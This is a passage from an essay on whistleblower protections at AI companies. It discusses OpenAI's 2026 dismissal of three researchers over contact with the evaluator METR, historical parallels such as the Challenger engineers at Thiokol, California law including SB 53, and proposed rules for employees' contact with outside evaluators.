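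Some of that evidence emerged in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and one of the directors who removed Altman, testified in October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the board's independent members. According to Tech Brew's summary of an investigation by The New Yorker, one of Sutskever's memos begins with a list of Altman's alleged patterns of behaviour, the first of which is "Lying".

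Sutskever testified that he kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the concerns disappear. He sent it using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He also acknowledged relying heavily on what another executive, Mira Murati, had told him, so parts of the memo were second-hand.

This testimony is consistent with WilmerHale's summary, since both describe a loss of trust. But the testimony explains much better why trust broke down, and it shows that even the chief scientist didn't feel able to raise his concerns openly. An employee who read only the summary wouldn't have learned either of these things. The testimony also suggests that lawsuits can lead people to say more as well as less, though Sutskever gave it almost two years after the events, when he no longer worked at OpenAI.

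A useful review of the 2026 dismissals would need to report more than WilmerHale's summary did. Without revealing a secret, the reviewer could state which rule each researcher broke, whether they could have known about it, whether OpenAI had dismissed others for breaking it, and whether the researcher's views on safety played any part.

### How Thiokol treated the Challenger engineers

Two engineers at Morton Thiokol, the booster maker, had a harder time after they testified about the Challenger accident. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign the recommendation to launch. At a closed hearing of the presidential commission in February 1986, a NASA manager gave an incomplete account of the night before the launch, and McDonald stood up and said that Thiokol had advised against launching at such low temperatures. His colleague Roger Boisjoly,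 who had argued from Utah against launching, gave the commission his memos, including one from July 1985 that warned of a catastrophe.

Thiokol then took away much of McDonald's responsibility and kept Boisjoly away from NASA during the redesign of the boosters. The commission's chairman, William Rogers, publicly criticised the company for appearing to punish them. Edward Markey, a member of Congress, proposed barring Thiokol from future NASA contracts. Thiokol gave way and put McDonald in charge of the redesign.

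Pressure from Congress could force Thiokol to restore a job title, but it couldn't make Boisjoly's colleagues work with him again. Some shunned him, and he went on sick leave that summer and never returned to his job. He later lectured on engineering ethics.

Rogers could object because the engineers had testified, the company had then changed their jobs, and it had no other obvious reason to do so. The order of events at OpenAI is also suggestive. In a Fortune opinion article, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and his two co-authors (2026) point out that OpenAI dismissed the three two days after signing a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with outside evaluators. The co-authors, who help AI whistleblowers, see this as proof that self-policing doesn't work. But OpenAI says it has a separate reason, and it had begun looking for a leak before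 it signed the accord. Casar's group cannot judge that reason until it sees the evidence.

### Whether OpenAI's staff have actually gone quiet

Many people say the dismissals have discouraged staff from speaking up. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. Wang worries that employees will be too frightened to tell auditors what is really going on, and several former employees have made similar predictions.

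These statements are plausible, but Korbak's is second-hand, Wang's is a fear about the future, and both researchers are in a dispute with the company. Mowshowitz observed that nobody still at OpenAI had commented on the dismissals. Staff might be silent because they are afraid, think the company was right, or don't know what happened.

OpenAI tolerated a good deal of public criticism, at least before October. While still an employee, Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. This tolerance supports the company's claim that it doesn't dismiss people for their opinions. It would also make the dismissals more alarming to colleagues who had taken such posts as a sign that it was safe to speak.

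The outside evaluators could collect better evidence by counting how many employees approach them each month without a manager's request, and how often people decline to answer interview questions. They could also survey staff anonymously about whether they had withheld anything and why. Without figures from before October, a low number would be hard to interpret, but a fall in later months or a large difference between teams would still be informative.

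### People who spoke after they left

Former employees can't lose their jobs for speaking, so they are often the first to describe a company's problems in public. But until 2024, departing OpenAI staff stood to lose equity they had already earned, which for many was most of their pay, unless they signed a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. The practice became public after one researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign, and OpenAI then dropped it.

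David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports on 12 major launches, left the company at about the time of the three dismissals. In an essay in The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI was rushing from launch to launch without enough care, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. In extracts published by thezvi, he said that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience in aircraft or nuclear reactor safety. OpenAI replied that it was working more with external evaluators and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

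Robinson had been much milder in public while still employed. According to Mint's *Who is David Robinson?*, in the month before his departure became public he posted that OpenAI was changing significantly by the day, but that he did not know whether it was changing fast enough.

The departing OpenAI leader gave reasons for leaving other than fear of speaking out. According to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, he said he could have stayed and fought for changes, but his team was so busy developing and testing systems that it had little time for them. He had also come to think that companies need outside pressure.

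Robinson's essay describes a culture, which is useful to readers deciding how far to trust OpenAI. An investigator would want more specific information, such as an example of a launch he thought should have waited and what the person who approved it knew at the time. Leaving doesn't free him to answer everything, because former employees usually must still keep company secrets. They also lose access to the documents that would support their account.

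### What whistleblower law protects

California has two main protections for someone in this position. Its general whistleblower law covers employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, either to a government agency or to someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on advanced AI, also protects some reports of dangers that may not be illegal.

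The SB 53 protection is narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must reasonably believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Covered employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

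An employee who sues under SB 53 must first show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. OpenAI could not win such a case just by citing a breach of trust.

But METR is neither a government body nor part of OpenAI. Nolan reports that Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, wrote that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations. Bullock thought the law probably shouldn't protect them, but he had no firm view on the dismissals because he didn't know what the three had shared. His position makes sense for outsiders in general, since otherwise an employee could hand trade secrets to any group that said it worked on safety.

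That objection is weaker when the company has invited the investigator and set the terms, but the law as Bullock describes it makes no exception for invited investigators. Korbak may have had some protection when he complained inside OpenAI that METR would get too little access, if he reasonably believed the danger was serious enough, but he would have had none if he had told METR the same thing.

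Employees in California are therefore safer talking to the attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, than to investigators OpenAI asked for help. An engineer who only wants to prevent another attack may not want to help the state win a lawsuit, and may talk to neither.

Legislators could close this gap by protecting truthful answers to an investigator hired by the company, if the answers are within the agreed scope of the investigation. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive contains a possible model. It lets a company appoint an outside body to run its internal reporting channel, so an employee who reports a breach of the law to that body can have the same protection as one who reports to a manager.

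In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

### What written rules on outside contact would change

A company can also tell its staff in advance what they may say. Anthropic's rules on sharing information with METR are a start, but a fuller set might say:

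- which outside people staff may talk to, and about which subjects
- which messaging system to use, and how long the company keeps the messages
- who decides doubtful cases, and how quickly
- that someone who breaks a rule by accident and reports it will get a correction, not a dismissal
- that anyone the company dismisses over outside contact will receive the reasons in writing and can appeal to someone independent of management.

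Under such rules, Korbak would have known whether he could use Signal to talk to Greenblatt. If the rules forbade it, OpenAI could have shown colleagues the rule he broke without revealing what he said. If they allowed it, the company would have needed a better reason. A record of the messages would also have protected both sides, although some employees would say less if they knew managers could read it. The company could ask the outside evaluator to keep the record and open it only when there is evidence of a leak.

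Clear rules can still forbid disclosures that should be allowed. Anthropic's staff may not discuss the architecture of its models with METR, which is a reasonable precaution against leaks. But Balesni and his colleagues worried that a change of architecture might stop people from reading a model's reasoning. An Anthropic employee with the same worry would know they could not take it to METR and would need another way to raise it.

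The company could let a few named evaluators hear about restricted subjects under strict secrecy. The evaluators could then tell the board, and a regulator if necessary, that a design was dangerous without describing how it worked.
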